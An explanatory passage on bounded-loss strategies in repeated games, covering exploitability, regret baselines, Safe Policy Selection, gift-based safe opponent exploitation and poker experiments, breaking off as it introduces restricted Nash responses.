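# Bounded-loss strategies for learning whether a counterpart is an exploiter

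## What does it mean to cap the loss while learning about a counterpart?

A bounded-loss strategy is a rule for repeated interactions that limits how much a player, the *agent*, can lose while learning how an unknown party, the *counterpart*, behaves. An *exploiter* is a counterpart that gains by taking advantage of the agent's cooperation or predictability. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and to online learning, the study of algorithms that must act while their data are still coming in.

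Often an agent cannot tell an exploiter from a reliable partner without giving the counterpart something to exploit. An agent that never takes this risk stays safe but learns little, because it normally never discovers when it was wrong to refuse. A trust experiment in Psychological Science found this pattern in people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Overall, they underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who received feedback on every stranger, trusted or not, were less cynical than those who received it only after trusting.

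Acting on a model of the counterpart carries the opposite danger. McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that any practical method of modelling an opponent relies on assumptions about it. An opponent that violates those assumptions, and can predict how the modeller will react to a given history, knows exactly how to play against the modeller. Bounded-loss strategies accept some risk of exploitation but limit the resulting loss. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a loss and on whether the limit applies to each round, the total or the average.

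### Safe payoffs and exploitability

A *stage game* is a single round in which each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions determine each player's payoff. A *repeated game* is n rounds of the same stage game, and the players may base later choices on earlier ones. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. A *best response* to the other player's strategy is one that earns the highest expected payoff against it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone.

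The examples use two stage games, rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is a *zero-sum* game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The prisoner's dilemma is a *general-sum* game, in which the players' payoffs need not add up to zero.

| Agent's payoff | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
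| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The counterpart faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would do better if both cooperated (3 each instead of 1).

The *security value* v is the highest expected payoff per round that the agent can guarantee whatever the counterpart does. Each mixed strategy guarantees its expected payoff against the counterpart action that hurts it most, and v is the largest of these guarantees. Game theorists call a strategy that secures v a *maximin* strategy, or a minimax strategy in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, the maximin strategy is to play each action with probability 1/3, which earns 0 on average against any counterpart, so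 v = 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection guarantees 1 and cooperation guarantees only 0, so v = 1.

*Exploitability* is the distance a strategy can fall below that value. Write u(σ, b) for the agent's expected payoff when it uses strategy σ and the counterpart plays action b. Then

exploitability(σ) = v − min over b of u(σ, b).

Suppose the agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a counterpart that always plays paper, its expected payoff is −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, so its exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has exploitability 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability p gets 1 − p from a defector, and its exploitability is p. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead defines exploitability as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own equilibrium value. In a two-player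 zero-sum game, the two definitions give the same number.

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies coincide, so an agent that plays its equilibrium strategy is safe. In other games, an equilibrium strategy can be unsafe. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. A driver gets 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and −10 in a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, which guarantees the security value of −1. Against a driver who always goes straight, the equilibrium strategy earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, which is 0.9 below the security value.

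Playing safe also means giving up possible gains. The uniform strategy in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock, and an agent that always defects may earn 1 point a round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating with a willing counterpart. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes the general-sum problem as a balance between bounding losses, playing well on current beliefs and taking calculated risks.

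### A learner with no protection

*Fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, does not cap the agent's loss. The agent counts how often the counterpart has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a counterpart that has played rock 60% of the time, to which paper is the natural response. The method is called "fictitious" because the agent acts as if the counterpart were playing a fixed mixed strategy with those frequencies.

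Now suppose the opponent knows the agent's rule, and the agent opens with rock and chooses rock whenever several actions look equally good. The opponent plays paper in round 1 and wins. The agent's record now holds one paper, so its best response is scissors, and the opponent plays rock. With one paper and one rock on record, paper has the highest expected payoff, and the opponent plays scissors. The record is then even, so all three actions tie, the agent goes back to rock, and the cycle repeats. The agent loses every round, so it loses n points in n rounds. Yet after every third round, its data match those of an opponent playing the harmless uniform strategy. More data of this kind would never reveal the problem, because the agent only counts how often the opponent plays each action and ignores the order, which is what the opponent exploits.

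Counting the counterpart's past actions fails this badly only when the counterpart can predict the player's next move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that if the counterpart settles on one action for good, a fictitious player eventually switches to a best response and stays there. When both players in a zero-sum game use the rule, the exploitability of their average strategies shrinks to zero, a 1951 theorem of Robinson's that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates.

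An opponent can predict the agent's moves with less knowledge than the example suggests. It may know the agent's general rule but not how the agent breaks ties. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) handles this case with a halving algorithm, which keeps a list of the tie-breaking rules still consistent with the agent's play and predicts the move that most of them imply. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list, so an opponent that starts with eight candidate rules makes at most three mistakes.

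Randomness is a partial remedy. In sampled fictitious play, the agent responds to a random sample of past rounds, which makes its next move harder to predict. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) proves a guarantee on the agent's shortfall against its best single action. The guarantee holds against adaptive opponents when the agent draws fresh randomness every round, but the paper also shows that with a single stream of randomness the shortfall can grow in proportion to n. This shortfall is only one of several ways to measure a loss.

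### Four baselines for a loss

A loss is a shortfall against something, and the literature uses at least four baselines. Consider ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which a wary agent defects four times and then cooperates. The counterpart uses tit-for-tat: it cooperates first and afterwards copies the agent's previous move. (C stands for cooperate, D for defect.)

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
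|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Counterpart | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| Agent's payoff | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent earns 23 points. Whether that is good depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Ten-round total | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Security value | 10 | −13 (a gain) |
| Best fixed action in hindsight | 34 | 11 |
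| Steady mutual cooperation | 30 | 7 |
| Best strategy against this counterpart | 32 | 9 |

Measured against the security value, the agent lost nothing, because it could guarantee only 1 a round and earned more than twice that. This baseline captures losses from exploitation but not from missed cooperation.

The best fixed action in hindsight is the single action that would have earned the most, holding the counterpart's ten moves fixed. The counterpart cooperated six times and defected four times, so constant defection scores 6 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 34. The agent earned 11 less than this, and that difference is its *external regret*. But no strategy could have earned 34 here. A tit-for-tat player answers constant defection with defection, so the agent would have earned 5 + 9 = 14 by always defecting.

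Steady mutual cooperation is the natural standard for a partnership, and comparing the agent's score with it shows how many points the agent lost through early suspicion. But it can't be the basis of a guarantee, because the agent cannot bring it about alone. Against a counterpart that always defects, no strategy earns more than 1 point a round, so the loss measured against this standard is at least 20 points over ten rounds.

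The remaining baseline is what the best strategy would have earned, given how the counterpart would have reacted to it. Against tit-for-tat in a game known to last ten rounds, that strategy cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, earning 27 + 5 = 32. The shortfall of 9 from this baseline is the *policy regret*. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) calls a closely related measure "disappointment", and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for strategies that change over time.

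Policy regret comes closest to what the agent cares about, but the record of play does not determine it. Suppose the counterpart had followed a fixed script that happened to contain the same ten moves. The table of moves would be the same, but constant defection really would have earned 34, and the loss would be 11 instead of 9. To know its policy regret, the agent must know how the counterpart would have reacted to moves the agent never made. Crandall notes that an agent therefore cannot compute policy regret during play against an unknown counterpart, and he shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to eliminate it.

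The choice of baseline can reverse the advice. Crandall compares always cooperating with always defecting over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, which are five times his, the cooperator averages 3 a round and the defector 1.2. Yet the defector has zero external regret and the cooperator has a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe the same conflict when both sides learn. Players that minimise external regret end in mutual defection, while a pair of tit-for-tat players earns three times as much but has external regret that grows in proportion to n. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that in some settings, keeping either external or policy regret low makes the other high.

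### What the cap covers

Once the baseline is settled, a cap can still apply to different quantities. A *per-round loss limit* bounds the expected loss in each round. Li and Huang's program for small poker games computes a strategy's exploitability before using it and rejects any strategy above a budget, which was 0.15 chips a hand in their main experiment. One of their test opponents first displayed a weakness and then punished the attempt to exploit it. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. The total permitted loss still grows with the number of rounds. At 0.15 chips a hand, the limit permits an expected loss of 120 chips over the experiment's 800 hands and 1,200 over 8,000.

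A *loss allowance* bounds the total expected loss over the whole interaction, however long it lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee, and in some games a player gives up surprisingly little to get it. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies symmetric zero-sum games, where the security value is 0. In these games, minimax play never loses in expectation but may win nothing. Standard no-regret play can win an amount proportional to n from a weak opponent, but may lose an amount of order √n to a strong one. The paper's algorithm keeps the winnings against a fixed weak opponent and holds the expected loss below a constant, provided the minimax strategy gives every action some probability. Rock-paper-scissors meets that condition, and its constant is at most 2 points, the difference between one win and one loss.

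A cap on the *long-run average* requires only that the loss per round shrink towards zero as the number of rounds, n, grows, so the total may keep rising. A total loss of √n is 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points after a million, while the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. McCracken and Bowling's method satisfies this kind of cap, and its total loss rises much more slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, its expected shortfall from the security value is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 points after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. An average cap alone does not limit the loss over any particular stretch of play. An agent can lose each of its first hundred rounds and still satisfy the cap, so it offers little protection if the interaction ends at round 100.

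All these caps apply to *expected* loss, the average over the random choices in the players' strategies and in the game. The *realised* loss, which is what the agent loses in a particular run, can be larger. An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random has exploitability zero, but its score after 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and it finishes 8 or more points down in roughly one run in six. Over 10,000 rounds the standard deviation is about 82. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma has an expected loss of 0.1 points per round against a defector, but in any one round it loses either nothing or a full point. Some results do cover realised outcomes, usually with bounds that hold with high probability, as *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* does for regret. An agent that cannot survive a bad run needs such a bound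 or smaller stakes.

Three families of strategy build on these ideas. Safe opponent exploitation starts from a strategy that secures the game's value and departs from it to exploit a modelled opponent only as far as a loss limit permits. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that instead depart only when "gifts" from the opponent's mistakes can cover the risk. No-regret learning moves probability towards the actions that have done best so far and keeps external regret growing more slowly than n. Forgiving forms of tit-for-tat return the counterpart's cooperation and most of its defections, so what they lose to a persistent defector depends on how often they forgive.

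## How can an agent act on an uncertain model of its opponent without falling below a safe payoff?

An agent that does not fully trust its model of an opponent can follow the model partway. It can decide how far without knowing anything about the opponent, because a strategy's exploitability depends only on the payoffs of the game. Opponent models need this kind of check. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has so far had only limited success in games with hidden information, and Li and Huang point out that when an agent acts directly on a learned model, the model determines how exposed the agent is.

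### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy *epsilon-safe* if its expected payoff in a round is at most ε below the security value v whatever the opponent plays, which means its exploitability is at most ε. They write SAFE(ε) for the set of these strategies. SAFE(0) contains only the maximin strategies. The set grows with ε and contains every strategy once ε reaches β, the gap between v and the worst payoff in the game. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1.

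McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, changes ε from round to round according to how well the agent is doing. A fixed ε would limit only the loss per round, so the total loss could keep growing, and the agent could never play a full best response against a weak opponent.

The agent must know the payoffs and see the opponent's action after each round. It also needs a schedule f(t), a positive amount that it adds to ε in round t. The average of f(t) over n rounds must shrink to zero as n grows. McCracken and Bowling use f(t) = β/t, which in rock-paper-scissors gives 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. The agent starts with ε₁ = f(1) and repeats four steps:

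1. From the strategies in SAFE(εₜ), choose the one with the highest expected payoff according to the model. Call it σₜ.
2. Draw an action from σₜ and play it.
3. Update the model with the opponent's action, bₜ.
4. Set εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + f(t+1) + u(σₜ, bₜ) − v.

Step 4 keeps a running balance. Each round, the agent adds a small amount, then adds whatever its strategy earned above the security value or subtracts any shortfall. The term u(σₜ, bₜ) is the strategy's average payoff against the action the opponent actually played, so the agent's luck in drawing its own action does not affect the balance.

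Suppose the model keeps predicting rock, so the agent wants to play paper, but the opponent plays scissors every time.

| Round | ε | P(paper) | P(rock) | P(scissors) | Expected result | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −1.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.25 | −2.08 |

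In round 1 the agent may follow its model completely. Each failure then moves it back towards uniform play. If the opponent had played rock in round 4, as the model predicted, the expected result would have been +0.5. The next ε would have been 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.95, which would have let the agent play paper almost every time.

The cap on the total loss follows from step 4. Write Lₜ = v − u(σₜ, bₜ) for the expected loss in round t, which is negative when the agent does better than v. Step 4 then reads εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + f(t+1) − Lₜ. Because σₜ is in SAFE(εₜ), the loss Lₜ cannot exceed εₜ, so εₜ₊₁ is always at least f(t+1). Adding up step 4 over n rounds gives

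L₁ + … + Lₙ = f(1) + … + f(n+1) − εₙ₊₁ ≤ f(1) + … + f(n).

McCracken and Bowling's proof covers only an opponent that takes the full εₜ every round, but the sum shows that no other opponent can take more. With f(t) = 1/t, the sum gives the cap of about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

The choice of f determines how much the agent can lose while testing its model. With f(t) = 1/√t, the cap on its total loss over 1,000 rounds would be about 62 points. McCracken and Bowling found in informal experiments that schedules shrinking more slowly than β/t made the agent more exploitable in the short run. A schedule that shrinks faster, such as f(t) = 1/t², also satisfies their conditions, and it caps the total loss below 1.65 points however long the game lasts, rather than capping only the long-run average. But after three rounds of the worst luck in the table, ε would be 1/16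 instead of 1/4, and the agent could barely test its model again until the opponent made a mistake.

### The rock-paper-scissors tournament

The cap doesn't guarantee that the agent will still beat opponents it understands. McCracken and Bowling tested this with 24 opponent-modelling programs from the first International RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) Programming Competition and a player that chose at random. Each experiment consisted of 50 tournaments in which every program played 1,000 games against every other. The researchers put one program at a time under Safe Policy Selection and left its opponents unchanged. Whenever the program recommended an action, the algorithm gave that action the highest probability that ε allowed.

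Safe Policy Selection raised scores significantly, at the 99% level, for 15 of the 24 programs. Four scores fell, none significantly. All 24 programs finished with positive totals, although five had negative totals without Safe Policy Selection. McCracken and Bowling then repeated the experiment with Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards whichever option has earned more. Its two options were to follow the program or to play at random. The table shows scores for six of the programs, each summed over 24 matches.

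| Program | Alone | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| ACT-R Lag2 | 1,790 | 1,784 | 1,373 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Knucklehead | −5,810 | 154 | −550 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The gains came mostly from matches that a program had been losing. RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder, the competition's strongest entry, by 519 points on its own and by 14 with Safe Policy Selection. Against the weak Peterbot it won 992 points either way. The loss of 14 exceeds the theoretical cap of 7.5 because the cap applies to expected losses. The score of a 1,000-game match between near-random players has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so even an average over 50 matches can easily be several points off. Across all the matches that programs had been losing, the average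 score with Safe Policy Selection was −3.7. In matches they had been winning, it lowered their scores by 4.5 points on average.

Hedge also raised the weak programs' scores, with 12 significant improvements, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. Safe Policy Selection did significantly better than Hedge for 16 programs and significantly worse for one, even though Hedge has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Hedge is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the better of its two options, while Safe Policy Selection is guaranteed only to stay near the security value.

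McCracken and Bowling attribute part of the difference to the strategies each method can use. Hedge can only mix the options it starts with, while Safe Policy Selection can use any strategy within the limit. Suppose the model predicts rock and the agent may risk 0.25 points. A mixture of three-quarters random play and one-quarter paper has exploitability 0.25 and earns 0.25 if the prediction is right. The strategy in round 4 of the earlier table has the same exploitability but earns 0.5, because it also plays scissors, which loses to rock, less often.

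Safety interfered with modelling in two matches against Peterbot, reducing ACT-R Lag2's winnings from 397 points to 196 and Knucklehead's from 803 to 279. McCracken and Bowling explain that a slight change in how an agent plays can trigger a different style of play in its opponent. This effect can also help. With Safe Policy Selection, Peterbot went from losing 794 points to Inocencio to winning 228, a far larger improvement than protection alone could have achieved. A cautious agent may therefore face an opponent that behaves differently than it would have without the caution, and the bound does not cover winnings lost that way.

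The tournament is good evidence that the cap lowers an agent's score only slightly in a game with known payoffs, visible actions and a thousand repetitions, but not that caution improves a model. McCracken and Bowling compare their method to insurance, where the premium is the small loss in score that a good modeller accepts. A perfect modeller would do better without the method, but an agent seldom knows in advance which opponents it will be able to model.

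The agent must also be able to search SAFE(ε), which contains infinitely many strategies. In rock-paper-scissors the constraints are linear, so a linear programme finds the best strategy. In larger games the agent may have to search an approximation of the set. McCracken and Bowling warn that the approximation must exclude every unsafe strategy, even if it also leaves out some safe ones, because the long-run guarantee fails if even one unsafe strategy is included.

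### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent using Safe Policy Selection starts taking risks before the opponent has made a mistake, so its expected total over any finite number of rounds n can fall below n times v. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, by Linus Jeary and Paolo Turrini, calls this the method's key theoretical drawback because the proof of safety holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. That is a little harsh, since the same proof caps the shortfall at every finite n. But the cap is above zero, so an agent with no margin for loss needs a stricter method.

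In *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012; journal version 2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm require an expected total payoff of at least nv against every opponent. Jeary and Turrini recount that the pair had conjectured in 2011 that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved this conjecture.

Safe exploitation is possible only where the opponent can make a *gift*, which means playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. When the opponent does this, an agent playing that equilibrium strategy earns more than v in expectation, and it can risk the surplus later without its expected average payoff falling below v.

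To apply this, the agent keeps an account, k, of the gifts it has received. The account starts at zero, and after each round

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(σₜ, bₜ) − v.

In step 4 of Safe Policy Selection with f(t) set to zero, the agent may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most kₜ, the current balance of its account. It can never lose more in expectation than the account holds, so k never becomes negative. After n rounds, k equals the agent's total expected payoff minus nv, so that total is at least nv.

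The condition is also necessary, at least for an agent whose strategy depends only on the opponent's past moves. Suppose some sequence of opponent moves leads the agent to play a strategy with exploitability greater than k. An opponent could play that sequence, exploit the strategy for more than k, and then switch to its own equilibrium strategy, which holds the agent to v for the rest of the game. The agent would finish below nv. Such an agent is therefore safe if and only if it never risks more than the gifts it has received.

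Plain rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts, because every action earns the opponent 0 against uniform play and is therefore a best response. Always playing rock is an obvious mistake, but it gives a uniform player nothing. The account stays at zero, so the strictly safe agent is limited to SAFE(0), which contains only uniform play, and it never exploits the opponent.

Suppose the opponent also has a fourth action, "forfeit", which pays the agent 1 point whatever the agent plays. Forfeiting is dominated, because the opponent would do better by choosing uniformly among the other three actions, so the value of the game is still 0. The opponent plays rock in every round except round 10, when it forfeits. The agent plays uniformly for the first ten rounds. The forfeit then raises k to 1, exactly the exploitability of always playing paper, so the agent can play paper with probability 1 in round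 11. If the opponent answers with scissors, the agent loses the point it was given and returns to uniform play, with no overall loss. If the opponent plays rock again, k rises to 2. In a 1,000-round game, the one forfeit lets the agent win another 990 points.

Strict safety therefore restricts the agent much more in some games than in others. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* relaxes this standard differently, by building a set of possible opponent strategies that contains the true one with high probability. The agent's expected payoff then stays above the minimax payoff with high probability, without the agent having to wait for a gift. The agent accepts a small risk that the true strategy lies outside the set.

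### Expected winnings and actual winnings

The account must contain expected winnings. A rule that lets the agent risk the points it has actually won can lose, although it may seem just as safe.

Suppose the agent plays two rounds of plain rock-paper-scissors. It plays uniformly at random in round 1. If it wins, it risks that point in round 2 by playing paper, the best choice under its model. If it draws or loses, it plays uniformly again. An opponent that knows this rule plays scissors in round 2. With probability 1/3, the agent wins the first round and then loses the second. Otherwise, its expected result in round 2 is 0. Its expected total is therefore 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3, which is below the game's value of 0.

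The opponent never made a mistake. The agent won round 1 by luck, and with uniform play it was just as likely to lose. Risking its lucky wins while keeping its unlucky losses turns a fair game into a losing one. If the agent continued for 1,000 rounds, staking a point whenever its actual score was above zero, it would lose about 20 points to this opponent in expectation. The expected account prevents this because it rises only when the opponent makes a worse choice, not when the agent gets lucky in uniform play.

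In poker, the agent often can't observe everything it needs to calculate the size of a gift. Even if both players show their cards after a hand, the agent sees only what the opponent did with the card it held, not what it would have done with another. The algorithms that Jeary and Turrini describe therefore assume that the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible in every situation the agent did not observe, and they credit the account on that basis.

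### Three ways to spend a gift

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms share the account but differ in when they draw on it.

Risk What You've Won in Expectation (RWYWE) lets the agent risk k, the amount it has won so far in expectation above the game's value, as soon as k is positive. In each round, the agent plays the strategy that does best against its model of the opponent among those with exploitability at most k.

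Under Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible (BEFEWP), the agent plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against its model until its accumulated gains above the safe payoff can cover the worst-case loss from an unrestricted best response. It then switches to that best response. If this uses up the gains, the agent returns to equilibrium play and builds them up again.

Under Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation (BEFFE), the agent saves its gifts for the end of the game. It switches to full exploitation only when its accumulated gifts could cover the possible losses from exploiting in every remaining round.

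An example with a small gift shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors makes one mistake that gives the agent 0.25 points whatever the agent plays, and otherwise always plays rock. Under RWYWE, the agent can immediately shift towards paper. It earns 0.5 in expectation in the next round and 0.875 in the round after, which raises k to 0.75 and then to about 1.6. From then on it can play paper every time. Under BEFEWP, the agent plays uniformly until k reaches 1, but uniform play earns nothing in expectation against rock, so k stays at 0.25 and the agent never exploits the opponent. BEFFE fails for the same reason.

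RWYWE thus makes better use of small mistakes but requires more computation, because the agent must find the best strategy within a limit every round. In a large game, this is much harder than finding an ordinary best response.

### Poker and imperfect equilibrium strategies

All three algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which is rarely available in large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so poker programs solve a simplified game that treats similar hands or bet sizes as identical, then translate the solution back. The result is an approximate equilibrium that is still somewhat exploitable, so SAFE(0) is unattainable and the original algorithms do not apply.

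Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game, v, with a baseline the agent can meet. For a base strategy σ, they define v′ as its expected payoff against the worst possible opponent, which equals v minus σ's exploitability. An algorithm is *prime-safe* if its expected payoff over the game never falls below v′ per round. The three algorithms then work much as before, but use v′ instead of v and a single base strategy instead of a choice among equilibria.

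The change can let an agent with a flawed base strategy fully exploit an opponent in a game where a perfect player, held to strict safety, never could. Suppose an agent's base strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, so that v′ = −0.25. Against an opponent that always plays rock, this strategy has an expected payoff of 0, which is 0.25 above v′, and the agent records the difference as a gift. After three rounds it has accumulated 0.75. Always playing paper has a worst case of −1, which is 0.75 below v′, so the agent may now do so and exploit the opponent fully. This is possible only because prime-safety is a weaker guarantee, which lets the agent lose 0.25 points a round to a strong opponent for as long as the game lasts.

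Jeary and Turrini tested their versions on enlarged forms of Kuhn poker. Each of the two players pays an ante of one unit, receives one card and has a chance to bet, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. The agent acted first, which is a disadvantage, so even perfect play loses slightly. Jeary and Turrini took four types of opponent from Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments, had the agent play 1,000 hands against each, and repeated each match-up 40,000 times.

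One opponent played at random and another played an approximate equilibrium. A "sophisticated" opponent stayed within 0.2 of equilibrium play at each decision. A "dynamic" opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response to the agent for the remaining 900, so it looked weak at first and then exploited any agent that kept treating it as weak.

The table gives results for the six-card game in antes per 1,000 hands. The base strategy here came from the unsimplified game and was nearly an exact equilibrium, so the adapted algorithms behave much like the originals.

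| Agent | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base strategy only | 140.7 | −37.6 | −41.2 | −61.1 |
| Adapted BEFFE | 171.7 | −37.0 | −42.0 | −61.1 |
| Adapted BEFEWP | 201.7 | −36.6 | −39.7 | −61.1 |
| Adapted RWYWE | 270.1 | −36.0 | −35.2 | −60.9 |

Against the random opponent, the adapted RWYWE nearly doubled the agent's winnings. Against the sophisticated opponent, it gained less than 2 antes in 1,000 hands, because an opponent close to equilibrium makes few gifts. The dynamic opponent is the most relevant test for an agent that may face exploiters. The agent built up gains while this opponent played randomly, and after the opponent changed strategy, the agent could lose at most what it had gained. It still finished 6 antes ahead of the base strategy.

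Saving gifts for the end did not help against the dynamic opponent. The adapted BEFFE did slightly worse than the base strategy in the six-card game and clearly worse in a second game with four bet sizes, where it lost 28.7 antes per 1,000 hands compared with 17.6 for the base strategy. This is probably because the agent kept acting on its model of a random opponent long after the opponent had changed. Jeary and Turrini report that the original BEFFE had the same weakness.

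The agent also played with weaker base strategies from simplified games, which lowered its guaranteed result. With a strategy translated from a three-card game, the adapted RWYWE won 481.3 antes from the random opponent, far more than with the near-exact strategy, probably in part because its account was larger. But its guaranteed result fell from −61.1 to −97.8 antes per 1,000 hands. In the game with four bet sizes, an agent that had learned with only one bet size had a guarantee of −297.2 instead of −55.6. It lost 154.7 antes to the dynamic opponent, while the agent with the near-exact strategy won 2.4.

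Prime-safety keeps an agent from making its position worse when it tries to exploit an opponent, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses the agent started with. That may be the strongest guarantee possible in a large game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) takes a similar view. It argues that the traditional standard is too strict, because computational limits leave even non-exploitative strategies exploitable, and introduces "adaptation safety", which requires only that adapting to an opponent not increase the agent's exploitability. Jeary and Turrini expect their methods to scale to full poker, but they tested them only on small games. They suggest that the adapted BEFEWP may be the more practical choice for full poker, since it needs only an ordinary best response each round.

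### Beyond zero-sum games and repeated rounds

The caps on loss also hold in games that are not zero-sum, because the proofs that the agent's losses stay within ε or k use only the security value and the payoffs in each round. An agent can therefore keep the same kind of account in the prisoner's dilemma, where v = 1 and full cooperation has exploitability 1.

A strictly safe agent must defect in round 1. If the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in that round and the agent earns 5, which is 4 more than v. This raises k to 4, so the agent can safely cooperate in round 2. The counterpart defects in that round in response to the agent's earlier defection, so the agent earns 0 and k falls to 3. From round 3 both cooperate, and k rises by 2 every round. Against a counterpart that always defects, k stays at zero and the agent never cooperates.

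The strict rule fails with a more cautious partner, one that defects first and then copies the agent. That partner never makes the opening gift, so both players defect forever and the agent never learns that its partner would return cooperation. Safe Policy Selection can avoid this because it starts with an allowance of ε = 1 in this game. The agent can therefore cooperate in round 1, losing one point, and the partner cooperates in round 2.

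The agent also needs an incentive to learn what kind of counterpart it faces. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the counterpart does, so an agent that predicts only the next move will always defect. To choose cooperation, it needs a model of how the counterpart will react later. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* offers another way to balance prediction and safety outside zero-sum games, in which the agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin that reflects the risk it will tolerate. Ganzfried suggests assuming that each opponent follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise plays a best response, rather than assuming a worst-case opponent.

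All of these methods assume that a round's payoff captures its full effect on the agent. McCracken and Bowling warn that their theoretical guarantee no longer holds when actions have effects beyond the immediate reward, such as changing the state of the game. In preliminary work, they found that the algorithm was not straightforward to extend to games with several states.

Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 considers lending a counterpart a key. The worst immediate result is a loss of 0.1 points, so the strategy passes the test. But if the counterpart copies the key, it can take another 0.1 points in each of the next 999 rounds, whatever the agent does, for a total loss of 100 points. Lowering ε after the first loss does not help, because the agent can no longer return to the game whose security value it was protecting. To restore the guarantee, the agent would have to measure safety over all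 future rounds before lending the key.

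## Can the agent gather enough evidence while staying within its loss limit?

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can search the whole set of safe strategies and see every move its opponent makes. In poker, the set is far too large to search directly, some of the opponent's mistakes come up very rarely, and a player who folds never shows their cards. The agent therefore has to find a profitable strategy within its loss limit and also gather the evidence needed to identify one.

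### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute cautious responses in very large games. They change the game so that, with probability p, the opponent must follow the agent's model of it for the whole hand, and otherwise may play freely. The agent doesn't see which case applies. It solves this modified game for an equilibrium, and its strategy in that equilibrium is called a *restricted Nash response*. At p = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a full best response to the model.

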